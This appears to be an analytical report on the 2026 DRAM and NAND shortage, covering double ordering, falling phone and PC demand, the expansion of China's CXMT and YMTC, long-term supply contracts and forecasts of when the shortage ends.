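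He did not say how much of the demand was false, and he did not blame panic for the whole shortage. He said AI was taking memory that cheaper phones would otherwise have used. He also expected data centres to be short of HBM for several years, because the capacity to stack and test it grows slowly.

Zhao expected the shortage to ease first for memory used in cheaper phones and computers. New production lines would take too long to qualify for AI data centres, so their output would go to consumer products, and distributors would release their stocks once prices peaked. He thought this could take nine months to a year, but added a personal guess that "there might be some turnaround as early as the third quarter this year". The full title of Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Street Too Bearish on Smartphones* (2026) gives that guess without the hedge, as "Memory Shortage to Ease in Q3". Lu (2026),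 in *SMIC Fourth-Quarter Profit Jumps 23% as China’s Chip Self-Sufficiency Push Pays Off*, is closer to what he said, reporting that the consumer shortage "could start to ease" that quarter.

Three months earlier, in November 2025, Zhao had worried that customers were ordering too few chips other than memory. "People don't dare place too many orders for the first quarter next year," he said, according to The Standard's *SMIC says worries over memory shortage prompt customers to hold back*. TrendForce's *Memory Shortage Reportedly Triggers Order Caution from Smartphone Clients, Pressuring SMIC* (2025) explains that a phone maker cannot finish a phone without memory. A phone maker that is unsure of its memory supply may therefore order too much memory and too few display drivers.

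SMIC moved capacity from phone and PC chips to specialty memory, memory-related logic and power-management chips. Phones provided 25.2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 14.3% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). SMIC still had record revenue of $3.19 billion that quarter, and its plants ran at 97.3% of capacity. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that demand for specialty memory and other AI-related chips had grown faster than SMIC expected.

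Zhao also had a commercial reason to predict an early recovery, since customers who believed him would order more chips from SMIC. He told analysts in February that SMIC was advising customers not to cut too many orders and to build up stocks for a rebound in the third quarter, and that some customers had begun to restore orders.

### How double ordering works

Suppose ten phone makers each need 100 units of memory a month, but suppliers can make only 900 units in total. If every phone maker orders 100 and the suppliers divide the memory in proportion to orders, each gets 90. If one orders 150 while the others still order 100, it gets about 129 and the others get about 86. Every phone maker therefore has a reason to order 150. When all ten do so, each gets 90 again, but the suppliers now see orders for 1,500 units, which makes the 10% shortfall look like 40%.

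The suppliers then expand to 1,200 units a month. They can still fill only 80% of orders, so memory seems scarce, but each phone maker now receives 120 units a month and uses 100. After three months, each has 60 spare units. The phone makers realise that memory is easy to get, stop inflating their orders and spend the next three months using up their stocks, so each orders only 80 units a month. Total orders drop from 1,500 to 800, and a third of the suppliers' capacity is idle, although phone sales have not changed.

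Inflated orders do not take memory away from other buyers if everyone inflates them equally, because suppliers can deliver only what they make. But they push up prices and encourage suppliers to build too much. Stockpiling makes the shortage worse, because the chips sit in a warehouse when another company could be using them.

Even a little stockpiling can raise prices a lot. On the February call, an analyst recalled Zhao's earlier rule of thumb, which was apparently that a 5% gap in supply can double the price of memory. If that is roughly right, panic ordering could explain much of the price increase in early 2026 but only a small part of the shortage.

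### The slump of 2022 and 2023

SMIC had been through an order freeze before, in 2022. It reported second-quarter revenue of $1.9 billion, up 42% from a year earlier, but Zhao warned that phone makers and other customers were freezing their orders. Bloomberg's *China's largest chipmaker warns of rapid freeze as smartphone demand skids* attributes the freeze to the weak economy and customers adjusting their stocks.

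Memory prices fell in the second half of that year. In 2023 YMTC's parent company lost heavily, and CXMT sold its memory for less than half what it cost to make. CXMT was still small and learning to make its products, so its losses were probably worse than a typical memory maker's.

Double ordering was probably only part of the cause, since consumers were also buying less. But the episode shows that a chipmaker's revenue can look healthy after its customers have stopped ordering, because revenue comes from orders placed months before. The record sales of late 2026 are therefore weak evidence that memory makers' new orders are sound.

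### The third quarter of 2026

Phone makers did not get the relief Zhao had hoped for. They shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter, 22% fewer than a year earlier, the largest fall in any quarter on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Memory cost them about 350% more than a year before. SMIC's revenue from phone chips fell 8% from the previous quarter, and in November Zhao said phone and consumer demand was still weak, 郑 reports.

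Zhao was partly right about prices. IDC says memory costs rose by a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter, after rising roughly 50% to 100% in each of the previous quarters. NAND prices began to fall in November. Distributors may have been releasing hoarded stock, but customers were also switching to other kinds of NAND.

His mistake was probably to assume that AI would mainly need HBM, leaving the ordinary memory from new production lines for phones and PCs. Cloud companies also bought large amounts of ordinary DDR5 for the servers that run AI agents. Zhao said in November that chipmaking equipment had also taken longer to arrive. Even on his original estimate of nine months to a year, relief would have come between November 2026 and February 2027, so the third quarter was always optimistic.

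### Customers priced out

IDC's smartphone forecasts show how much real demand high prices have destroyed. They count phones shipped, so memory orders that never become phones don't inflate them. The largest cut came in February, in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026). *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a research report written by the AI model Claude, gives the earlier forecast of a 0.9% decline.

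| Date of IDC's forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | not given | Hetzscholdt |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | IDC |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | IDC |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | −2.9% | IDC; Hetzscholdt |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | 快科技 |

The largest losses are in cheap phones, where memory makes up more of the cost. Companies shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Apple's shipments fell by 4% and Samsung's by 5.8%, while Xiaomi's, Oppo's and Vivo's fell by between 29% and 35%, according to Gibson's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). In *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026), IDC also blames the US-Iran war for the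 decline, because it raised oil prices and transport costs.

Forecasts for PC sales have followed a similar path. In February IDC (2026) expected sales to fall by 11.3% in 2026 and then level off. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that IDC now expects them to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027.

If sales fall, a company can end up with too much memory even if it ordered only what it expected to need. For example, a phone maker might order memory for 100 phones and then be able to sell only 80.

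The December forecast for 2026 is better than August's, but this may be a sign of panic. It puts the fall from 2025's 1.27 billion phones at 14% instead of 16.7%, which adds about 34 million phones to 2026, while IDC cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million. Gibson quotes an IDC analyst, Kiranjeet Kaur, who said in October that some phone makers had raised their production plans despite weak sales because they expected components to be scarcer in 2027. Some of the extra 34 million phones may therefore be production moved forward from 2027. Kaur warned that these companies could end up with unsold phones, and retail phone sales in China fell by 22% during the November shopping festival.

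Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall by only 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). That is about half the fall IDC expects, but both firms say memory is still scarce. If phone and PC makers' inflated orders had caused most of the shortage, the large fall in their sales should by now have led to widespread cancellations and lower DRAM prices.

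### The risk of a glut

The fabs that memory makers are building now will open into a weaker market if AI companies buy less, but many of their future sales look secure for now. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to Gangwar. Hetzscholdt reports that SK hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that suppliers are asking for minimum prices and advance payments. A company that pays in advance probably intends to use the memory, so prepaid orders are less likely to be duplicates.

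Committed orders could still prove too large. In February Zhao compared AI companies to builders of railway stations and motorways for future traffic. He said they wanted to build ten years' worth of data centres in one or two years and had not fully worked out how they would use them. A cloud company can genuinely want every chip it orders in 2026 and need far fewer in 2028. The half of capacity without such commitments is even less protected against a fall in demand.

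Investors became less confident in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and what they would earn from it. In late November, Hetzscholdt put Nvidia's shares about 37% below their highest price of the previous year. Falling share prices make it harder for companies to raise money for the next data centre, although they do not cancel memory orders.

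Suppose data centres take 60% of the world's memory and then cut their purchases by a fifth. That would free 12% of all memory, and phone makers, PC makers and other buyers would have to buy 30% more to use it up. IDC expects phone shipments to grow by only 3.1% in 2028. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC's analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI cools off. Device makers could put more memory in each phone or laptop, as many did before the shortage, but probably not enough to absorb the extra supply quickly.

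Chipmakers have also been ordering equipment early, much as phone makers order extra memory. SMIC spent $8.1 billion on plants and equipment in 2025, above the initial guidance of about $7.3 billion given in Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes): Storage price increase* (2025). Zhao said SMIC had expected delivery times to lengthen because everyone was ordering at once, and wanted spare capacity so it would not lose customers. This makes sense for one company, but if every memory maker does the same, together they will build more than customers need.

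Zhao said in November that AI demand could prolong the industry's upturn, according to 郑. A general DRAM glut looks unlikely in 2027, when IDC expects supply to remain limited. The risk is greater from 2028, when more fabs will be running and cloud companies will know more about what their data centres earn.

### What stocks and cancellations would reveal

The most direct test of stockpiling is to compare how many chips device makers receive with how many they use. If a phone maker receives 100 million chips in a quarter and builds 80 million phones with one chip each, its inventory grows by 20 million chips. Company accounts usually give the value of inventory instead of the number of chips, so if the price of a chip has quadrupled, a company with no more chips than before can report memory inventory worth up to four times as much. The number of weeks the inventory would last is a better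 measure.

The timing of cancellations would help to distinguish panic ordering from a drop in phone sales. In late October 2025, phone makers were waiting 26 to 39 weeks for LPDDR5X memory, according to TrendForce. If waiting times shortened and memory orders fell sharply while phone sales held steady, many of those orders had probably been duplicates, but if phone sales fell too, the cause was probably weaker demand for phones. Counterpoint reported in November that major Android phone makers had cut production orders, but their sales had already dropped steeply, so those cuts are not good evidence of panic ordering.

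If distributors and traders had hoarded large amounts of DRAM and expected prices to fall, they would rush to sell it, which could push the spot price below the contract price. At the end of November, the spot price was falling slightly but was still well above the contract price.

Data centre operators could have the largest hidden stockpiles, because they buy more memory than phone and PC makers do. A cloud company might hold memory for servers that still lack processors or for buildings that still lack power. Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for solid-state drives partly because they already had large stocks. If American cloud companies gave the same reason for cutting DRAM orders, panic buying would look like a much larger part of the shortage than it does now.

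## How much relief Chinese capacity can bring, and when

CXMT's extra output of ordinary DRAM in 2027 will probably equal between 1% and 5% of the DRAM the world made in 2026. That would ease the shortage but not end it, and most of the chips will go to Chinese buyers. More relief should come in 2028, when the big three's new fabs also begin to fill. The NAND shortage is already easing, partly because of YMTC.

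### Who expects relief

In *New memory player CXMT begins mass production of DRAM platform* (2026), Patrizio argues that CXMT will reduce pressure on the market even if it sells only in China. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* goes further and describes CXMT and YMTC as preparing to flood the market. It cites a UBS estimate that Chinese makers would add 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, DRAM and NAND combined. Device makers hope this view is right because they need the chips.

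Some investors fear the same outcome. On 28 July, the day after CXMT's shares began trading, Samsung's shares fell by about 13% and SK hynix's by about 14%, according to The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026). Investors' worry that spending on AI had peaked also contributed to the falls.

Wang and colleagues think such fears are exaggerated for at least the next two years. UBS is even more sceptical about CXMT, and expects it to supply 7% of the world's DRAM by volume in 2026 and 8% in 2027, according to Money Today's *China's DRAM producer CXMT secures 14 trillion won in 'ammunition'* (2026). Samsung and SK hynix also predict a long shortage, but they have an interest in saying so because customers who expect shortages sign long contracts. SK hynix also had to reassure shareholders after its share price fell by 56% between its peak on 25 June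 and 30 July. UBS and SemiAnalysis sell research to investors on both sides, so their estimates deserve more weight.

Several industry executives told Nikkei Asia in February that the Chinese expansions would mainly serve local demand, and few people dispute this. The disagreement is about how many chips the expansions will produce, and whether chips sold in China help buyers elsewhere.

### Why a new fab fills slowly

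A fab that opens in 2027 will deliver only a small part of its planned output that year. Engineers first have to install and calibrate hundreds of machines, then run trial wafers through the whole process to find and fix the steps that ruin chips. CRN Asia reports that new lines typically need nine to twelve months to reach meaningful yields.

Experienced manufacturers also increase wafer production gradually. In October 2025, TrendForce relayed a South Korean report that SK hynix's new M15X plant would start at about 10,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and reach 50,000 by the fourth quarter.

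Suppose a fab starts its first wafers in January and steadily increases production to 100,000 wafer starts a month in December. A wafer takes about three months to process, so only those started by the end of September become chips that year. That is about 340,000 wafers, or 28% of the 1.2 million that the full fab could process in a year. If 60% of the chips work, compared with 90% in a mature fab, the new fab makes about 19% of the working chips it will eventually make in a year.

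Customers then have to qualify the chips, and a PC maker usually repeats some of the tests even when a familiar chip comes from a new fab. Chinese phone makers that already use CXMT's memory should finish qualification sooner than a first-time foreign buyer, which is another reason Shanghai's early output is likely to stay in China.

TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that new DRAM plants across the industry will increase production meaningfully only in the second half of 2027 and make a substantial difference to supply in 2028.

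### An estimate of CXMT's extra DRAM in 2027

A year's average capacity is a better guide to output than its year-end capacity. SemiAnalysis puts CXMT's year-end capacity at 265,000 wafers a month in 2025, 350,000 in 2026 and 420,000 in 2027. Averaging the figures for the start and end of each year gives about 307,500 wafers a month in 2026 and 385,000 in 2027, an increase of 77,500.

By SemiAnalysis's figures, CXMT's average HBM capacity rises by 25,000 wafers a month between the two years, which leaves an increase of 52,500 for ordinary DRAM. A CXMT wafer produces about 70% as much memory as the average wafer worldwide, so that increase is equivalent to about 37,000 average wafers. World capacity should average about 2.13 million wafers a month in 2026, so CXMT would add 1.7% to world supply.

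The low case assumes that CXMT uses 60,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2027. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported that number as CXMT's plan for 2026. The low case also uses UBS's forecasts, which imply that a CXMT wafer provides 57% as much memory as the average wafer.

In the high case, CXMT adds 100,000 wafers a month in Shanghai in 2027, as The Korea Times says it plans to, and keeps HBM at 30,000 wafers a month. It also makes a third of its 2027 wafers on the new G5 process, with 50% more chips per wafer and no loss of yield.

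| Change from 2026 to 2027 (wafers per month) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in average capacity | 77,500 | 77,500 | 92,500 |
| Increase in wafers used for HBM | 42,500 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Increase in wafers for ordinary DRAM | 35,000 | 52,500 | 80,000 |
| Memory per wafer, compared with the world average | 57% | 70% | 70%, plus the gain from G5 |
| Extra output, in average wafers | 20,000 | 37,000 | 99,000 |
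| Extra output as a share of 2026 world supply | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |

The G5 assumption matters most. Changing it alone raises the middle case from 1.7% to 3.6%, because G5 also increases the output of wafers CXMT already processes. Changing any other assumption alone moves the result by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Relief in 2027 therefore depends more on how well CXMT converts its existing lines in Hefei and Beijing to G5, whose yield is still unknown, than on how quickly it fills Shanghai.

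Other forecasts fall within this range. If world supply grows by 15% in 2027, UBS's market-share forecasts imply that CXMT will add output equal to about 2% of 2026 world supply. Those from SemiAnalysis imply roughly 3%, assuming CXMT's share rises evenly between 2025 and 2027. None of the three cases allows for processing time or poor yields on new lines, so all are slightly generous in that respect.

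YMTC could add a little more. If its third fab reaches 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and half of that capacity makes DRAM, this would be well under half a percent of the world's DRAM supply that year.

HBM could take up more of CXMT's growth in 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT's average capacity will rise by another 75,000 wafers a month that year, with 35,000 of those going to HBM. The remaining 40,000 will go to ordinary DRAM, a smaller increase than in 2027. If Beijing pushes CXMT to make more HBM for Chinese AI processors, phone and laptop buyers will benefit less from the Shanghai site.

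### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap between supply and demand differ far more than estimates of CXMT's output. TrendForce puts the DRAM shortfall at 1% to 2% in 2026 and expects it to widen in 2027. Wang and colleagues estimate a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027. In April, Digital Today relayed a forecast that supply might meet only 60% of demand through 2027.

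Part of the difference probably comes from what each forecaster counts as demand. A phone maker that wanted 100 million chips at 2025 prices may want only 80 million at 2026 prices. Counting the 20 million it no longer orders makes the gap between supply and demand look much larger. The 60% forecast also predates the cuts to phone sales forecasts.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the gap will be about 13% of demand in 2027, a figure that already includes CXMT's growth. If that is right, the gap without the growth would be about 13.7% in the low case, 14.3% in the middle case and 16.5% in the high case. CXMT's expansion would therefore close between 5% and 21% of the gap that would otherwise exist, and 9% in the middle case. TrendForce estimates a much smaller gap for 2026, which the extra output in the middle case would cover entirely.

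The effect on prices could be larger than these percentages. Zhao Haijun's apparent rule of thumb is that a 5% gap in supply doubles the price. If the rule also works in reverse, an extra 1.7% of supply would leave prices about a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been. This is the best argument for taking a small amount of extra Chinese DRAM seriously, although the rule is rough and long-term contracts limit how far many prices can move.

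### The big three's new fabs

CXMT's expansion matters most in 2026, because the big three have little room for more machines. SK Securities, a brokerage, expects new Korean fabs to be finished in the first half of 2027, according to a South Korean report from March reposted by SemiWiki (2026). Samsung and SK hynix would start large-scale equipment installation later that year, and each would then have room for another 150,000 wafers a month. Micron's first new Idaho plant will open in 2027 at the earliest, so most of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the company to add that year probably has to come from its other sites.

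| Wafers per month added (SemiAnalysis) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 85,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
| Samsung | 15,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| SK hynix | 60,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Micron | 30,000 | 90,000 | 115,000 |
| CXMT's share of the total | 45% | 26% | 20% |

CXMT supplies nearly half of the new wafer capacity in 2026, when the other three makers can add the least, so the objection that the Chinese expansion comes too late is weak. By 2028, those three will be adding almost four times as much capacity as CXMT, and each of their wafers holds more memory.

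But the big three will use many of their new wafers for HBM. Samsung told investors on 29 October that the next two HBM generations, HBM4E and HBM5, would need larger chips and many more layers of metal wiring. Each gigabyte of HBM will therefore displace more ordinary DRAM than it does now, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026). CXMT still uses most of its wafers for the ordinary memory that PC and phone makers need.

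### Whether Chinese buying frees chips for others

Suppose Alibaba needs 100 units of DRAM, which it has been buying from Samsung, and CXMT increases its output by 20 units. If Alibaba buys those 20 and orders only 80 from Samsung, Samsung can sell the other 20 to someone else. A PC maker in Taiwan could then benefit from CXMT's expansion without testing a CXMT chip. But if Alibaba still buys 100 from Samsung and uses CXMT's chips to build extra servers, Samsung has no extra DRAM to sell to other customers.

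Some evidence suggests that Chinese buyers have replaced foreign memory with Chinese memory. Financial News (2026) reports that CXMT quickly took over demand for ordinary DRAM in China as the big three moved production to HBM. In that account, CXMT replaced supply the big three had already withdrawn, so it did not free chips they were still offering. *A Death Blow to Samsung INICS Corporation?* (Jeon, Lee and Kim, 2026) likewise describes CXMT as filling a gap in general-purpose memory. Other buyers presumably still gained, because without CXMT, Chinese companies would have competed for more of the big three's remaining output.

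The best evidence of where freed memory goes comes from late 2026. Some Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 server DRAM orders early in the fourth quarter, except for volumes under long-term contracts. North American cloud companies quickly took what they gave up, according to TrendForce findings in 권 (2026), *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. The report does not say that the Chinese companies switched to CXMT, so it does not confirm the first step of the argument. But it suggests that chips given up by one cloud company are likely to go to another.

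PC and phone makers would then benefit mainly through lower prices, since a cloud company that has bought enough memory stops bidding for more. They may not get more chips from Samsung or SK hynix. The two companies' PC DRAM output is forecast to fall in 2027, which suggests that Chinese purchases won't free many of their chips for PCs.

CXMT is pushing further into server memory for data centres, Li (2026) reports in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26, accelerates server memory*. According to The Korea Times, CXMT recently priced its 64-gigabyte server modules above Samsung's and refused Huawei a discount. Chinese buyers also cannot yet get everything they want at home. The same Korea Times article relays a report that Xiaomi will buy LPDDR6, the next generation of phone memory, from SK hynix because CXMT has been slower to develop it. Chinese phone makers will therefore still compete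 with foreign ones for the newest chips.

### Contracts for 2027 and beyond

Long-term contracts determine who bears the shortage. SK hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). In October, Samsung said it had signed ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. It has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and is still receiving requests for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

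Reports differ on how much of Samsung's output the contracts will cover, and when. Chen (2026) wrote in *Samsung* in July that the company was moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. 권 describes the same percentage as a target for 2030, so the share committed in 2027 may be smaller. Patrizio's statement that customers have bought up the big three's output through 2027 is too strong for either company.

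Contracts that guarantee delivery concentrate the shortage on buyers without them. Suppose buyers want 100 units of DRAM in 2027 and suppliers make 87. If contracts guarantee delivery of 50 units, the remaining buyers want 50 but can get only 37. Their shortage is 26%, compared with 13% across the whole market.

If CXMT did not grow as the middle case assumes, buyers without contracts would be nearly 29% short. The extra Chinese output therefore helps these buyers more than its share of world supply suggests, provided it reaches them. Less of it will reach them if CXMT signs long-term contracts with Huawei and Alibaba.

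More contracts can also shrink the uncontracted supply even as total output grows. If suppliers make 15% more memory but raise the share under contract from 50% to 65%, the amount left for other buyers falls by about a fifth. Some device makers may avoid this because Samsung is now offering contracts to phone, car and network companies as well as data centre operators. Small manufacturers that cannot commit to several years of purchases are in the worst position.

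### Forecasts of the shortage's end

| Forecaster | Forecast for memory |
|---|---|
| TrendForce, November 2026 | DRAM still short in 2027, but contract prices possibly flat in the second half |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | DRAM short until possibly 2028 |
| Intel's chief executive, early 2026 | no relief until 2028 |
| Samsung, October 2026 | supply tight through 2028 |
| SK hynix, October 2026 | demand above supply through 2030 |

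CSIS reports the forecast by Intel's chief executive. Intel sells PC and server processors, so it loses sales when customers cannot get memory and has less reason than a memory maker to exaggerate the shortage. IDC (2026) similarly said in June that the imbalance would last beyond 2027 in some important parts of the market.

Samsung's argument for a shortage in 2028 is fairly strong because it rests on construction times. The company expects chipmakers to invest much more in 2027, but says this will add little memory in 2028 because new fabs take too long to build and equip. But fabs already under construction should add substantial capacity in 2028, so a shortage that year also requires demand to keep growing quickly. Samsung had also predicted in July that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026.

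SK hynix's forecast extends much further, to 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports it alongside record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion. Fabs planned in 2026 could be running well before 2030, so construction times alone don't justify the forecast. It depends on demand from AI companies continuing for four more years, and no memory maker can know whether it will.

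High memory prices could strain that demand. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), a TrendForce report from August, forecasts that large cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, while memory's share of it grows from 47% to 68%. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Their memory bill would rise from $93 in 2026 to $202 in 2027, while their spending on everything else, including the processors, buildings and power equipment they need to use that memory, would fall from $105 to $95.

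Cloud companies could build fewer data centres, put less memory in each server or refuse to pay the expected prices, and any of these would end the shortage sooner. In July, TrendForce called the effect of memory costs on cloud investment a key uncertainty. In late November, it lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for DRAM and NAND after some cloud companies cut orders, according to Yicai's *机构：预估2027年存储器产值增速放缓* (2026).

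DRAM would still be expensive under the lower forecast. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion in 2027, almost 50% above the annualized revenue of the third quarter of 2026. If suppliers ship 15% more memory than that quarter's annualized volume, the average price would be about 30% higher than it was in that quarter. Prices could therefore stop rising in the second half of 2027 and still be well above the levels that led phone and PC makers to cut production in 2026.

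### NAND

The NAND shortage is ending sooner because supply is growing quickly while demand weakens. TrendForce estimated a shortfall of 4% to 5% in 2026, according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*. In July, TrendForce expected more downward pressure on prices in the second half of 2027. By November it predicted an earlier decline, with contract prices falling by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and all types of NAND getting cheaper from the second. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) attributes the change to Chinese cloud companies ordering fewer solid-state drives.

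YMTC is adding more NAND wafers than Samsung, the largest supplier. Omdia expects YMTC's output to rise from 2.01 million wafers in 2026 to 2.50 million in 2027, and Samsung's from 4.77 million to 4.85 million, according to The Investor. Major Korean NAND expansions will not come until 2028. YMTC accounts for about 15% of the world's NAND shipments, so its increase would add roughly 3.6% to world supply if memory per wafer stayed the same. That is close to the whole shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026.

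TrendForce expects total NAND output to rise by 25% to 30% in 2027 as manufacturers add production lines, stack more layers and store more bits in each cell. YMTC's extra wafers would account for only about an eighth of that increase.

Omdia's figures also cast doubt on how soon YMTC will make much DRAM. Omdia expects the third Wuhan fab to produce 575,000 NAND wafers in 2027, an average of 48,000 a month. Reuters' sources expected the entire fab to reach only 50,000 a month by then, with half reportedly reserved for DRAM. If Omdia is right, either the fab will add capacity faster than those sources expected or most of the DRAM will come later. The South Korean brokerage Hana Securities is even more optimistic about NAND, expecting YMTC's capacity to grow from 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 270,000 at the end of 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌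 공급 판도 흔든다*.

TrendForce's forecast that NAND will become plentiful is more convincing than an earlier prediction of shortage from Silicon Motion, which makes the controller chips inside solid-state drives. According to TechSpot, Silicon Motion warned that 2027 would be the worst year yet for NAND availability because suppliers would serve cloud companies first, but that was before the order cuts and the price fall in November. TrendForce does allow that AI agents could create enough demand for fast drives to absorb some of the new supply.

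Phone and PC makers will get only part of the benefit. A phone needs both DRAM and NAND, so cheaper NAND lowers the cost of making it but does not let a manufacturer that has run out of DRAM build more phones.
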